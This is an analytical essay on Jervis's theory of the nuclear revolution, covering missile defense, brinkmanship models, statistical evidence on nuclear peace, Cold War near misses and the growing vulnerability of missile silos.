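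The example of the silos helps explain why negotiators could accept 100 interceptors around missiles. Suppose each interceptor always stops one warhead, and the victim of the ten-warhead attack uses all 100 to save 50 silos. Those 50 survive, along with 38 of the others, so the victim has 88 missiles left instead of 40. Suppose the attacker also has 100 interceptors around a city when the other side's 400 surviving warheads arrive. At least 300 get through. A defense of this size can double a weak retaliatory force, but it cannot protect a country from retaliation. The exception for capitals fits the theory less neatly, because defending a capital protects millions of residents. But it also protects the leaders who would have to order retaliation.

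The treaty's preamble also justifies limiting defenses as a way to help slow the race in offensive arms. A country that expects its rival to intercept some of its missiles has a reason to build more.

The two governments did much less about the weapons that made silos vulnerable. The Department of State (1972) sent the treaty to President Nixon together with an interim agreement on offensive missiles, which it described as limited in scope and time. The interim agreement capped missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile. The table above suggests that two countries could keep their totals at 1,000 missiles and still, by adding warheads, make a futile attack tempting.

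According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. He argued that American relations with Russia no longer had to rest on a threat of mutual destruction, and that the treaty hindered defenses against terrorists and "rogue states." Jervis's theory applies less to the second argument. Glaser points out in the roundtable that the theory's advice against missile defense holds only when both countries can destroy each other, and that a small arsenal such as North Korea's is a different case. But Russia has to judge even a limited defense by what it could become.

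### What the 1989 book added

In his 1978 article, Jervis treated nuclear weapons as one case within a general theory of the security dilemma. His 1989 book, *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, is about how mutual vulnerability affects politics between superpowers. He predicted that they would stay at peace, have few crises and avoid pressing their advantages to the limit. He also expected the status quo to be fairly easy to maintain, and political outcomes to depend little on who had more nuclear or conventional forces.

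The book's best-known line is that mutual assured destruction "is a fact, not a policy." Critics had attacked it as a policy. Don Brennan, an arms controller who favored missile defense, had drawn attention to the acronym MAD in the early 1970s to argue that planning for mutual destruction was crazy. Jervis replied that each superpower could destroy the other whatever its leaders planned, and that this did not oblige them to aim only at cities or to fire everything at once.

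As Lawrence Freedman explains in the roundtable, Jervis distinguished four things that people meant by MAD. Some meant a plan to answer any attack with total destruction, which Jervis thought was a caricature of American policy. Others meant that a nuclear war would escape control even if leaders tried to limit it. A third group concluded that nuclear weapons could only deter other nuclear weapons, so the West needed stronger conventional forces to protect Europe, a view Jervis rejected. In the fourth version, which he preferred, the mere possibility of losing control makes leaders cautious before a war starts, and perhaps during it.

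This mechanism explains how a threat can work even if no sane person would carry it out. Jervis wrote in *Le débat sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité* (1989) that the Soviets would not attack Western Europe if they saw even a one-in-twenty chance of nuclear war, unless their own security was at stake. In the inequality used earlier for Brodie's argument, if retaliation does 1,000 in damage and has a 5 percent chance of happening, an attack would be worthwhile only if the prize were worth more than about 53. Jervis illustrated the loss of control with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An American spy plane strayed over Siberia, the commander of the US bomber force sent his alert orders uncoded, and Soviet forces shot down another spy plane over Cuba without orders from the Kremlin.

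Jervis used the same reasoning against an extreme form of the stability–instability paradox, which the strategist Glenn Snyder proposed. According to the paradox, leaders who feel sure that a war will not become nuclear have less reason to avoid a conventional one. He accepted the logic but argued that the chance of escalation never falls to zero, so nuclear weapons always discourage conventional war to some extent. Glaser thinks Jervis went a little too far in concluding that conventional defenses added little.

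Jervis also attacked the idea, held by the strategists Paul Nitze and Colin Gray, that a country wins a war by ending up better off than its enemy. He objected that such a country could still regret having fought.

### Whether deterrence counts as defense

Jervis's use of "defense" is unusual because it includes a threat to kill millions of people in retaliation. He drew on Glenn Snyder's distinction between deterrence by denial, which convinces an enemy that an attack would fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces an enemy that an attack would bring it more harm than gain. Nuclear Policy 101's *Deterrence* (2025) teaches the same distinction. Trenches deny an attacker territory, whereas a submarine-launched missile cannot hold territory or save a city. Punishment is very old, and Jervis mentions the Spartan raids on Athenian fields that Thucydides described, but it was only one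 element of deterrence before nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons are also hard to fit into the definition of the offense–defense balance that Glaser and Kaufmann offered in reply to critics of the concept. Their definition measures the cost of taking territory. This works well for a line of forts, but a retaliatory force does nothing to stop an army from crossing the border.

The offense-defense balance can still apply to nuclear weapons if the attacker's goal is redefined from taking territory to escaping retaliation. The balance is then the cost of destroying or intercepting enough of the other side's missiles, relative to the cost of those missiles. Glaser similarly compares the difficulty of damage limitation with the difficulty of retaliation. The revised measure still helps to explain whether an arms race will die out and whether striking first is advantageous, and for those purposes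 Jervis's equation of mutual vulnerability with defensive advantage seems sound.

The comparison between nuclear deterrence and conventional defense breaks down if war comes anyway. Suppose strong conventional defenses would hold a country's losses in a war to 1 percent of its population, while a failure of nuclear deterrence would kill 50 percent. Deterrence by punishment is then safer only if it makes war less than one-fiftieth as likely. Trenches also work against an enemy who is reckless or misinformed, whereas punishment works only on one who understands the threat and cares about the losses.

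Some strategists never accepted that punishment had replaced denial. William Borden argued in a 1946 book that each side would spare the other's cities and attack military targets, that defense might be possible, and that a country should prepare to win a nuclear war. Jervis sided with Brodie, although he noted that there were too few atomic bombs in 1946 to do the damage Brodie had in mind. The conditions Brodie described came only with the hydrogen bomb. Who is right depends mostly on whether a state can limit the damage to itself, and Borden's ideas look much better if it can.

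### Rivalry over resolve

Jervis admitted that the security dilemma could return in another form. When security depends on threats, each side must believe the other would run terrible risks rather than give up its vital interests. A government might buy missiles to look determined, and a rival that did not match them might look weak. If one side can look more determined only by making the other look less so, they can't both be secure.

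Jervis argued that states judge how likely an opponent is to stand firm in a particular dispute, rather than comparing resolve in the abstract, and that a state is most likely to stand firm over what matters most to it. Washington and Moscow could both convincingly threaten to fight for their own territory. The defender also has an edge because a state trying to change the status quo has to start the confrontation, and its victim has to wonder where the demands will stop.

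That answer works best for territory near a state's own. West Berlin was a Western enclave a hundred miles inside East Germany, and American leaders did not think they could defend it with conventional forces. According to Gavin, the economist Thomas Schelling advised President Kennedy in July 1961 to plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining" if fighting broke out there. President de Gaulle of France thought the city mattered little materially but feared how others would interpret a retreat. The United States had to demonstrate its resolve over territory that its opponent might care about more.

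Jervis was more dismissive of the idea that a bigger arsenal proves resolve. He thought third countries and, to a lesser extent, the Soviets had learned to care about missile totals mainly by listening to Americans argue about them. If the side with fewer missiles makes clear that it sees no meaningful difference, the side with more can't safely count on it to back down.

Some evidence supports Jervis. Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* discusses the work of Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who argues that nuclear superiority helps states in crises. When another scholar, David Logan, reworked Kroenig's models, he found no significant effect of superiority on how crises ended. There have been few nuclear crises, so the statistics cannot rule out a small effect. They also don't measure what governments believe, and a government that believes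 in superiority may keep buying missiles even if they bring it no advantage.

### Limited nuclear strikes

A more serious challenge to Jervis is that a state could use a few nuclear weapons at a time. His argument so far assumes a choice between peace and total war. But one side might destroy a remote military base, or explode a warhead high above a city, to show that it is serious. It might also destroy the other side's missiles a few at a time. The victim could attack cities in return, but it would then lose its own. It could instead reply with equally limited attacks on missiles, but the side that started with fewer would run out first.

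In the 1970s, US Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger wanted options for limited strikes of this kind. Jervis agreed that they would not let the United States disarm the Soviet Union. But weapons that could answer a limited Soviet attack could also support an American attempt to change the status quo, and the Soviets could not know what a future president would do with them. If limited strikes are a real possibility, relying on submarines no longer separates offensive forces from defensive ones, and the superpowers drop from World 4 to World 2.

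Jervis replied that a limited nuclear war requires the victim's cooperation, because nobody would start one without being confident that the other side accepted the rules. He advised the United States to insist publicly that the idea was mad and that any nuclear war would get out of control. He also thought it reasonable for the United States to be privately ready to fight a limited war. This position is clever but awkward, because it depends on keeping the preparations from undermining the public statements.

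Schlesinger answered critics like Jervis well, arguing that if the nuclear balance was as robust as they believed, his new limited options could not upset it or start an arms race. Jervis acknowledged in the roundtable that he had not given this problem his full attention, partly because he was trying to win a political argument. He had thought limited options were dangerous because they could encourage arms races and an unjustified faith that leaders could control the use of force.

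Both could be right if limited options leave the submarines safe but change what leaders think they can get away with. A government that believes a nuclear war can be controlled may take risks that it would otherwise avoid with the same missiles. In that case, the defensive advantage Jervis saw in mutual vulnerability depends on leaders recognizing it. The same was true in 1914, when the technology favored the defense but the generals believed it favored the offense.

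## Whether mutual vulnerability prevents war

The argument that nobody can win a nuclear war is stronger than the argument that nuclear-armed states will therefore keep the peace. Discussions often combine three claims: that mutually vulnerable states will not fight a nuclear war, that they will not fight a major conventional war because it might turn nuclear, and, most strongly, that they will not fight each other at all. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, treats the unlikelihood of nuclear war and major conventional war as the theory's main prediction. He finds agreement even in the four recent critical books he reviews that major war between nuclear-armed states has become less likely.

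Nuclear-armed states have fought each other. Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other in 1969, and India and Pakistan have fought several times since both acquired nuclear weapons. Most of the disagreement is about whether nuclear weapons have prevented major conventional war, and how.

### How a suicidal threat could work

Suppose two countries can each destroy the other, and one seizes a border province even though the other had threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. Carrying out the threat would lead to the destruction of the victim's own cities and would not bring the province back. The attacker can foresee this, so the threat may not deter it. Brodie's logic of retaliation is most convincing when the enemy has already destroyed the victim's cities. It is much weaker for smaller attacks, because mutual vulnerability makes it irrational to start a nuclear war even in response to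 aggression.

Schelling's answer, in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, was the "threat that leaves something to chance." A government can threaten to take steps that might lead to nuclear war without anybody choosing it, such as putting its forces on alert or sending troops into a place where fighting could spread. Schelling compared this to rocking a boat with an opponent in it. Neither person would capsize the boat deliberately, but one may rock it until the other gives in.

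The political scientist Robert Powell developed this idea into a theory of crises as contests in running risk. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of all-out nuclear war it would run in order to prevail. This depends on what the state would gain by prevailing, what it would lose by backing down, and how bad a nuclear war would be. Here is an example with invented values:

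| | Defender | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Prevailing | 0 | 30 |
| Backing down | −100 | 0 |
| Nuclear war | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Highest risk worth running | 10% | about 3% |

The defender gains nothing by prevailing, since it only keeps what it has, but it would lose 100 by backing down. That equals its expected loss from standing firm at a 10 percent risk of nuclear war. The challenger would only be giving up a prize it never had, and a 3 percent risk is enough to cancel the value of that prize. If both sides know these numbers, the challenger should see that it will lose any contest in risk-taking and should not start one. This formalizes Jervis's view that the defender of the status quo has the advantage.

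A crisis can start when the challenger is unsure how much risk the defender will accept. Suppose the challenger suspects that the defender cares much less about the issue and would accept only half a percent of risk. The challenger could make a move that creates a 1 percent risk of nuclear war unless the defender yields, and plan to back down if the defender holds firm. It gains 30 if the defender yields and loses 10 on average if the defender holds firm, so the move is worthwhile if the challenger thinks the chance that the defender will yield is above one in four. A challenger that puts that chance at one in three will therefore start a crisis, and if it has misjudged the defender, both countries run a 1 percent risk of nuclear war.

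Avey sees a tension here for the theory of the nuclear revolution. Mutual vulnerability is supposed to make war less likely, but war becomes more likely if both sides take risks at the same time. And if the defender usually has more resolve, it is unclear why the defender would have to take risks at all. Avey therefore treats risk-taking as a possible consequence of nuclear stalemate, not part of its foundation. That seems reasonable, but anyone who accepts this view still has to explain why a nuclear-armed state would fear retaliation for a conventional attack.

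Older accounts of brinkmanship mostly left out the conventional military balance. Powell's 2015 model includes it by assuming that using more conventional force makes a challenger more likely to win if the war stays limited, but also makes the war more likely to turn nuclear. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threats of limited conventional action in nuclear crises need a military option that can succeed without reaching the level of escalation the challenger wants to avoid.

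### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965, Glenn Snyder argued that a stable nuclear balance would make states less inhibited about starting conventional wars, including large ones, and about using a few nuclear weapons. Jervis replied that the chance of escalation never falls to zero, which limits this stability-instability paradox but does not remove it.

Powell's model produces a similar paradox through a different mechanism. A sharper danger of escalation makes large wars less likely and small ones more likely, because a weak state with nuclear weapons can start a small fight when its stronger enemy is afraid to hit back with full force. Snyder attributes limited war to confidence that escalation won't happen, whereas Powell attributes it to the stronger side's fear that it will. A small war between two nuclear states therefore does not tell us much until we know what each government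 was thinking.

*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons dramatically reduces the probability of conventional war. If that is right, making retaliatory forces more secure could lead to more conventional wars. Suppose two rivals with vulnerable forces would fight one war in a century, with a 20 percent chance that it turns nuclear. With secure forces, the chance per war might fall to 5 percent, but if they then fought four wars, the expected number of nuclear wars would still be 0.2. Secure forces reduce that number only if the number of wars grows by a smaller factor than the risk per war falls.

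In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. A larger battle followed two weeks later, and fighting broke out on another part of the border in August. Moscow hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites, and the two governments opened border talks in October.

These clashes refute the claim that nuclear states never fight, but they are a poor example of Snyder's paradox because the nuclear balance was not stable. China had tested its first bomb only in 1964, and its arsenal was tiny next to the Soviet one. Although China was the weaker side, it started the fighting in March, which is closer to Powell's version. But Chinese leaders could hardly have been confident that the Soviet Union was too frightened to escalate.

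Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, found that conflict between China and the Soviet Union was low from 1949 to 1964, rose substantially once both had nuclear weapons, and subsided after about two decades. The rise also followed a bitter split between the two communist parties, so its timing is weak evidence that nuclear weapons caused it.

The 1999 Kargil conflict is the clearest case of a war between two nuclear-armed states. A year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India fought to retake them with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but did not send its forces across the line. More than 1,000 people died, above the usual threshold for calling a conflict a war.

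Powell reads Kargil as support for his model. In his account, Pakistan cared more about Kashmir, India had the stronger army, and the danger of nuclear war kept India from using its full strength. The weakest part of this reading is its explanation of India's restraint. Bailo and Goldsmith contrast two well-known accounts. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur cited India's army chief during the war, who said that India stayed behind the Line of Control mainly to win international support. Sumit Ganguly, another specialist on South Asia, thought world opinion could not have restrained a government facing an angry public and an election, and inferred that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal had. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the matter. Pakistan withdrew that summer under military and American pressure, so even if nuclear weapons encouraged the attack, they did not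 make it succeed.

**India and Pakistan, May 2025.** In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, saying it was targeting militant groups, not the Pakistani military. The two air forces fought a large battle, and both countries sent drones across the border. On May 10 India attacked several Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, where the Pakistani army has its headquarters. Pakistan struck Indian bases, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire the same day. Far fewer people died than in the Kargil war.

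India used force over a much wider area than in 1999, when it would not cross the Line of Control even to drive out an invader. Both countries' nuclear arsenals had grown since then. This fits Snyder's paradox if Indian leaders had become more confident that they could fight without setting off a nuclear war. It fits Powell's version less well, since Pakistan's nuclear weapons held India back less than they apparently had at Kargil. But neither army invaded and the fighting lasted four days, so both governments acted as though escalation was possible.

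Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, offers another possible explanation for such short, intense campaigns. In his model, a conventional war can turn nuclear by accident at any moment, so longer wars are more dangerous, and evenly matched armies fight longer. In an example with invented values, a war has a 2.4 percent chance of turning nuclear if each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, the war ends almost three times as fast and the nuclear risk falls to 0.9 percent. Governments that fear escalation may therefore use more force at the start. Schram applies this to the Soviet Union's crushing of the Hungarian revolution in 1956 and to Indian actions in Kashmir in 2019. The model assumes that a large opening attack does not itself raise the risk of nuclear war, an assumption Schram thinks future research should relax.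 The strikes on Pakistani air bases are a good reason to question it, since such strikes can look like the start of an attempt to disarm the other side.

### What the statistics can and cannot show

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states across the international system. When both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, war was much less likely, but the pair took more risks in lower-level disputes. When only one had them, disputes and wars were both more likely. These results seem to support both the claim that nuclear weapons prevent major war and the stability–instability paradox.

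Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, retested whether nuclear weapons affect conflict, using methods they considered more appropriate. They found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars and were neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more wars. Earlier work had implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. That figure is suspect because standard statistical models tend to produce such extreme estimates when a category contains few or no wars. The best-fitting estimate of the odds is then close to zero, however short the record.

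The results also depend on which pairs of states are compared. Bailo and Goldsmith compiled yearly records for 14,566 pairs of states from 1954 to 2010. Only 44 pairs ever had nuclear weapons on both sides, and 25 of those had no conflict. Some, such as Britain and France, were allies. Most non-nuclear pairs, like Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about, so their peacefulness doesn't show how India and Pakistan would have behaved without the bomb. India and Pakistan account for about 2 percent of the years in which both members of a pair had nuclear weapons, but for roughly a quarter of the conflict among nuclear pairs, as Bailo and Goldsmith measure it.

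Their own solution was to build an artificial comparison for each of three hostile pairs of states. They made a weighted combination of other pairs whose record of conflict was similar to the real pair's before both its states had nuclear weapons, then compared the two in later years. India and Pakistan had more conflict after 1990 than their artificial counterpart, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not, and neither did the United States and North Korea, for whom there were only a few years of data. The result for China and India fits Powell's model, which predicts less conflict when neither side cares much about the dispute. The India–Pakistan result is hard to interpret because an insurgency broke out in Indian Kashmir at about the time Pakistan acquired the bomb and could explain much of the extra fighting.

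A rough calculation shows how little the record can settle. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, the United States and China, the Soviet Union or Russia and China, and India and Pakistan add up to 172 years in which both members of a hostile pair had nuclear weapons. They fought one war, Kargil. Whether that is surprisingly peaceful depends on how often such rivals would have fought without nuclear weapons:

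| War expected once every | Wars expected in 172 years | Chance of one war or none, if nuclear weapons make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.7 | 49% |
| 50 years | 3.4 | 14% |
| 25 years | 6.9 | under 1% |

The record is strong evidence that something restrained these countries if rivals like these would normally have fought every 25 years, but it is about what chance would produce if they would have fought once a century. India and Pakistan fought three wars between 1947 and 1971, but the United States and the Soviet Union had never fought a war with each other, so there is no obvious rate to use for all four pairs. A low number of wars could also have causes other than nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the superpowers would have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons, because both remembered the Second World War and were fairly content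 with its outcome.

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) distinguishes four models of a nuclear crisis and argues that each applies in different circumstances. If that is right, a study that pools all crises could find that nuclear weapons have a small average effect even though they matter greatly in some crises.

### Deterring and compelling

Statistics are more informative about threats than about wars, because governments threaten each other far more often than they fight. Political scientists distinguish deterrence from compellence, which aims to make an opponent do something, such as leave a territory. Sechser and Fuhrmann argued in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) that nuclear weapons help with deterrence but not with compellence. They developed the argument in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book.

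Their data cover 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. Because some episodes had several states on one side, there are 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, and challengers without them 32 percent. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not, the rate was 16 percent. After adjustment for the stakes, conventional power and other factors, the predicted success rate was 29 percent for nuclear challengers and 41 percent for the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Nuclear challengers were also about as likely as others to make a show of force, 78 percent compared with 74 percent, which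 does not suggest that nuclear weapons made them bolder.

Sechser and Fuhrmann give several reasons why nuclear threats work better for deterring than for compelling. A compellent threat often concerns something the challenger wants to possess, which a nuclear weapon can destroy but not seize. Using one would also bring sanctions and isolation, and might lead other states to acquire nuclear weapons. Most importantly, a state making demands rarely has its survival at stake. Britain wanted the Suez Canal open in 1956, and the United States wanted its diplomats back from Tehran in 1979, but neither would have fought a nuclear war to get what it wanted. In the earlier example of resolve, a state that would lose 900 out of a possible 1,000 by backing down would rationally run a risk of up to 90 percent to hold on. Few demands on another country are worth nearly that much.

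The main objection is that threats are not a random sample. A target that expects to lose may give in before anyone threatens it, and the data don't record that success. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that states in a weaker position stay out of crises they can see coming, so the crises that do occur involve well-matched opponents and the nuclear balance does not predict who wins. They expect nuclear capabilities to matter when a threat comes as a surprise, because the target had no chance to avoid it. Their case studies are Japan in 1945 and the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969.

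Sechser and Fuhrmann anticipated part of this objection. If nuclear states picked only the hardest fights, their demands should concern territory or leadership more often than other states' demands do. Instead, 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned these issues, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. A statistical model that estimated both who makes threats and who succeeds gave similar results, but it only partly solves the problem because it needs assumptions about crises that never happened.

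Whether Soviet coercion of China succeeded in 1969 depends partly on the definition of success. Sechser and Fuhrmann count two Soviet demands that year. China did not meet the first, to withdraw from Zhenbao Island. It met the second, to negotiate over the border, but only after some fighting, so that demand failed by their strict rule but succeeded by a looser one.

Kroenig defended his findings on nuclear superiority at Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, arguing that they survive many robustness tests and rest on a well-established data set of international crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that about 85 percent of the crises in that data set contain no coercive threat. The data set lists the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. This criticism seems right about compellence, but a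 crisis can also test deterrence, which Sechser and Fuhrmann's own data leave out.

The evidence on deterrence is thinner. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. This fits the modest version of the theory, in which nuclear weapons limit how far states go in a dispute but do not prevent disputes.

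### Near misses and accidental war

Even if no leader would choose a nuclear war, one might begin through an accident, a false alarm or a commander acting alone. The Cuban missile crisis supplies most of the evidence. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, describes several incidents besides those Jervis used:

- The American air force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten long-range missiles at a test site in California, then launched the tenth, unarmed, on a routine test at the height of the crisis.
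- When the American spy plane strayed over Siberia, the US fighters that took off to escort it home carried nuclear missiles, which their pilots were able to fire.
- Officers at a missile base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own authority.
- On October 28, American air defense headquarters received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. An operator had loaded a training tape into the system.

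Slantchev nevertheless concludes that the danger of accidental war is quite slight. Warning systems give false alarms all the time, so their operators expect errors and check other sensors for confirmation. During the Tampa alarm, officers waited for the explosion, probably because an attack with a single missile made no sense. Launch procedures require codes from the president and at least two people acting together. These are good reasons to doubt that one faulty computer could start a war. Slantchev also calls the launch safeguards foolproof, but the officers in Montana had found a way around them.

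On October 27, 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer on board later recalled that the exhausted captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo before others calmed him, but the commander of another submarine on the same mission doubted this story. If the officer's account is accurate, the outcome depended on a conversation among a few men who had no contact with Moscow.

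On September 26, 1983, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, a Soviet satellite system falsely indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was a malfunction. He reasoned that an American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

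Some accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Skeptics reply that his job was to report warnings, that he had no authority to launch missiles, and that Soviet leaders would probably have wanted confirmation from radar, which would never have come. But radar detects warheads only in the last part of their flight, so leaders who believed the satellites would have spent the minutes before then preparing to fire, at a time when they seriously feared an American attack. It is reasonable to think that Petrov's judgment removed a real danger, even if war would have been unlikely without it.

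A near miss shows how many safeguards failed but not how reliable the remaining ones were. If the Soviet leadership would have ignored a mistaken report 999 times in 1,000, the false alarm of 1983 posed little danger, but if it would have ignored one only nine times in ten, the danger was serious. The absence of nuclear war doesn't narrow this range of estimates much. At a constant risk of 1 percent a year, there would still have been a 46 percent chance of no nuclear war between the first Soviet test in 1949 and 2026.

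Mutual vulnerability should make false alarms less dangerous. A government whose submarines will survive any attack can wait to see whether the warheads are real, while one that relies on silos, as the Soviet Union largely did in 1983, is under pressure to launch on warning. However, safeguards against accidents also weaken Schelling's threat. If the chance of losing control were negligible, a state could attack a nuclear-armed neighbor with conventional forces with little to fear, and Snyder's paradox would apply in full.

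## Whether retaliatory forces can still be hidden and protected

The security that Jervis saw in mutual vulnerability lasts only as long as each side's retaliatory forces can survive a first strike. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that these forces are getting harder to protect. They made the case in "The New Era of Counterforce," a 2017 article in *International Security*, and summarized it in the journal's policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them in silos and bunkers, by hiding or moving them, and by building so many that some would survive. Lieber and Press think that accurate warheads have undermined hardening and better sensors have undermined concealment. Arms reductions since the Cold War have also left an attacker with fewer targets.

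### Destroying a silo

Whether a warhead destroys a silo depends mainly on two distances. The lethal radius is how far from the silo the warhead can explode and still destroy the missile inside. The typical miss distance, which specialists call circular error probable, is the radius of a circle around the target within which half of all warheads land. Ryan Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula:

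chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ typical miss distance)²)

If the lethal radius equals the median miss distance, the chance of destroying the target is one half, because half of the warheads land inside the lethal radius. The ratio of the two distances is squared because the chance depends on area. Each time the lethal area grows by the size of the circle that catches half the warheads, the chance of landing outside it halves. A lethal radius twice the miss distance covers four such circles' worth of area, so 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, of warheads land too far away. A lethal radius half the miss distance gives a 16 percent chance of success. The formula applies when misses scatter evenly around the target.

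The lethal radius grows with the power of the explosion and shrinks with the hardness of the silo, which analysts measure as the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). Accuracy matters far more than power, because halving the miss distance helps an attacker as much as making the explosion eight times larger.

Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. By the formula, the typical miss distance fell from about 2.7 times the lethal radius to about 0.55 times. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and the warheads failed independently, each silo would have a 0.91 × 0.91, or 83 percent, chance of surviving the 1985 warheads, so about 166 would survive. With the 2017 warheads, the chance would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent,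 and about two would survive.

The brief does not specify how hard the silo is or how often the missiles fail, so it is worth checking how much these matter. Ryan Snyder puts the hardness of American silos at 2,000 psi and that of Russian and Chinese silos at no more than about 1,500. For a warhead of 100 kilotons, roughly seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and a silo of 2,000 psi, the figures of 9 and 90 percent imply miss distances of about 465 and 94 meters. Here is what happens if only the hardness changes:

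| Silo hardness | Lethal radius | Chance of destruction, 465 m miss distance | Chance of destruction, 94 m miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 psi | 336 m | 30% | over 99% |
| 1,500 psi | 189 m | 11% | 94% |
| 2,000 psi | 171 m | 9% | 90% |
| 3,000 psi | 149 m | 7% | 82% |

In 1985, reinforcing a weak silo greatly improved its chance of surviving an attack. It helps little against the newer warheads, since even at 3,000 psi only about six of the 200 silos would survive two warheads each. The psi figure is also a simplification. Ryan Snyder notes that a silo might survive a 500-kiloton explosion that reaches 1,000 psi but not a one-megaton explosion that reaches the same pressure, because the larger blast pushes for longer. Scholars who have compared the simple formula with a more detailed American military method found either that the two agree or that the simple formula predicts slightly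 fewer surviving silos.

Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, reports that Lieber and Press expect some of today's warheads to fail but none to miss. If they are right, most of the remaining 10 percent comes from missiles and warheads that break down, the true miss distance is below 94 meters, and extra concrete would help even less than the table suggests. Such accuracy would also reduce an old problem called fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next one heading for the same target. Lieber and Press argue that a warhead that explodes now destroys its silo, and one that fails to explode does not interfere with the next.

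Accuracy may also make a first strike less horrifying to the attacker. An accurate smaller warhead can destroy a silo even if it explodes high enough to produce little fallout, so far fewer civilians would die. Ludvik thinks this makes a first strike much more attractive, especially in a crisis.

Better fuzes, as well as better guidance, contributed to the improvement. *Burst Height Compensating Super Fuze* (2017) describes a new fuze for American submarine warheads. A warhead that would have overshot its target now explodes above it. More warheads therefore explode close enough to destroy a silo, although the missiles are no more accurate. Counting missiles and warheads under an arms control agreement would not reveal such a change.

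### Conventional weapons against silos

Ryan Snyder has studied whether non-nuclear weapons could destroy missile silos. The Tomahawk, a cruise missile launched from American ships and submarines, carries about half a ton of explosive and can burrow some seven meters into the ground before exploding. The shock throws the missile in a nearby silo against its supports. Snyder calculates that a Tomahawk can do this to a Russian or Chinese silo from about six meters outside its wall. Adding the silo's three-meter radius gives a lethal radius of about nine meters. The American government gives the typical miss distance of its precision weapons as less than three meters. At three meters, a Tomahawk would have a 99.8 percent chance of destroying the silo, and the JASSM, a smaller cruise missile launched from aircraft, would have a 92 percent chance. Against harder American silos, the chances would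 be about 98 and 74 percent.

These results conflict with the earlier argument in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) that a conventional weapon must hit a hardened target directly, while a nuclear weapon need only land close. If Ryan Snyder is right, a near miss is enough for a conventional weapon too, and the area within which an explosion would destroy a Russian or Chinese silo is about eight times as large as the silo's cover. But Lieber and Press are still right that jamming, air defenses and bad weather can make weapons less accurate in war than in tests. If jamming tripled the Tomahawk's miss distance to nine meters, its chance of destroying the silo would fall to about one half. The same six extra meters would make little difference to a nuclear warhead with a lethal radius of 171 meters.

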